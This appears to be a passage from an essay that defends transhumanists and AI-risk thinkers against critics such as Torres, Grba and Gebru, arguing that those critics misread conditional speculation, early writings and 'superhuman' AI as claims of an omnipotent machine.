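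The comparison is a good defence of grouping these people together. But none of the four shared assumptions is that intelligence is unlimited or can do anything, so the omnipotence belief is not part of what they have in common. Brennan also objected that Torres tends to treat anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting them all. For example, an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Globaia, which made a guide to the 2024 paper, similarly cautions that not everyone associated with these movements holds every view described.

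Dejan Grba's essay linking AI speculation to fantasies of omnipotence relies on much of the same criticism. Grba acknowledges that effective altruism and the study of existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future) are "not monolithic", but he is less careful about transhumanism. He calls the singularity one of its tenets, although Hughes's 2013 survey found many transhumanists who were not singularitarians. He also writes that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would emerge, but Bostrom's 2014 book has a chapter on possible routes, including AI, simulated brains and biological enhancement, and another on how fast the change might be.

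### Four ways to misread a futurist

Critics often take a conditional statement about what physics might permit and report it as a prediction. In the discussion of *A Superlative Schema*, a commenter called jimf wrote that the most extreme futurists "expect to outlast the heat-death of the universe", either by making a new universe or by reversing entropy. Utilitarian asked whether they really expected this or only hoped for it, since many things would have to go right, some of them against the known laws of physics. Jimf gave the example of Frank Tipler, who had predicted something of the kind. But Kurzweil had said that growth would be unlimited only if people could reach other universes, and Bostrom had merely reported that some people speculated about creating them.

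Another mistake is to treat one author's views, usually Bostrom's, as those of the whole movement. R. U. Sirius, who introduced an interview with Torres in Mindplex Magazine, remarked that Torres relies heavily on Bostrom's views, and Cegłowski's 2016 talk was largely a response to Bostrom's book. Grba, for example, writes that purpose, virtue, love and justice are not central to the transhumanists' utopia of "surpassing bliss and delight". His source is Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a short literary piece written as a letter from a blissful future being. It cannot show what thousands of other people value. Nor is it a good guide to Bostrom's own values, since he asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) how people could find purpose and meaning once technology had solved their practical problems.

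Futurists also change their minds, so critics can mislead readers by presenting an early text as a present view. In a 2007 comment on *The Superlative Summary*, jimf recalled a message from 2004 in which an insider at Yudkowsky's institute said that he had "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI. Nobody on the mailing list had seemed shocked. Jimf concluded that the institute's supporters still believed in 2007 that one amateur might create an AI by accident over a holiday. But the man no longer seemed to be an insider, and Utilitarian, who supported the institute's aims, agreed that the chance of such an accident was close to zero.

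Jimf himself described three stages in Yudkowsky's thinking. At first, Yudkowsky presented AI as the next step in the evolution of intelligence, whether or not humanity survived. Later he presented it as humanity's rescuer and held that more people died with every second of delay. By 2007 he saw it as the main danger. Jimf had found the early vision noble and thought each change made the ideas worse, while Utilitarian had found the early writings appalling and thought Yudkowsky had improved. Both would have agreed that a quotation from 1997 did not describe his opinions ten years later.

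Treating "superhuman" as if it meant "omnipotent" or "omniscient" is the mistake that leads most directly to the omnipotence belief. Gebru and Torres call AGI a "presumably all-knowing system", but a machine that matched people at most mental work would be no more all-knowing than people are. Grba writes that in many stories about AI we can replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. That is true of Tim Urban's "omnipotent God on Earth", but not of most of what transhumanists wrote when they discussed the subject carefully. Bostrom and More, for example, both described obstacles a superintelligence would face, which would make no sense if it were a deity.

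### When the critics were right

Some transhumanists besides the young Yudkowsky did make the claims their critics attributed to them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom jimf quoted under *The Superlative Summary*, estimated that developing his company's existing software far enough to "create Singularity" would cost about five million dollars. Utilitarian called such statements ridiculous and attributed them to "self-deception, salesmanship, or both".

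Goertzel's estimate was far too confident, and that is reason enough to criticize it. It did not include a claim that the resulting AI would be omnipotent. Wood similarly concedes that transhumanism and the singularity have each attracted a "shadow" of bad attitudes, such as complacency about risks or certainty that everything will turn out well. He admits that these attitudes put people off the ideas he wants to defend.

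Critics can also object to the influence of these movements without settling what their members believe. Grba reports that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave more than $412 million in grants for research on the risks of AI between 2012 and 2024. Whether or not the recipients expect AI to have severe limits, people can reasonably ask who decides how to spend such sums and which present problems get less money as a result.

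Utilitarian suggested a better way to argue about overconfidence. When jimf called the futurists' projections "extremely, extremely dubious", Utilitarian asked which projections he meant and what probability he would give them. Jimf replied that a number would only create a false sense of precision, but he put the chance of an amateur creating an AI over Christmas at a "fat zero". Utilitarian agreed about that case but thought a large and talented team was more likely to succeed, and offered to help pay for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions. AI Impacts has since carried out several such surveys, so critics of overconfident forecasts can now compare those forecasts with the opinions of thousands of researchers.
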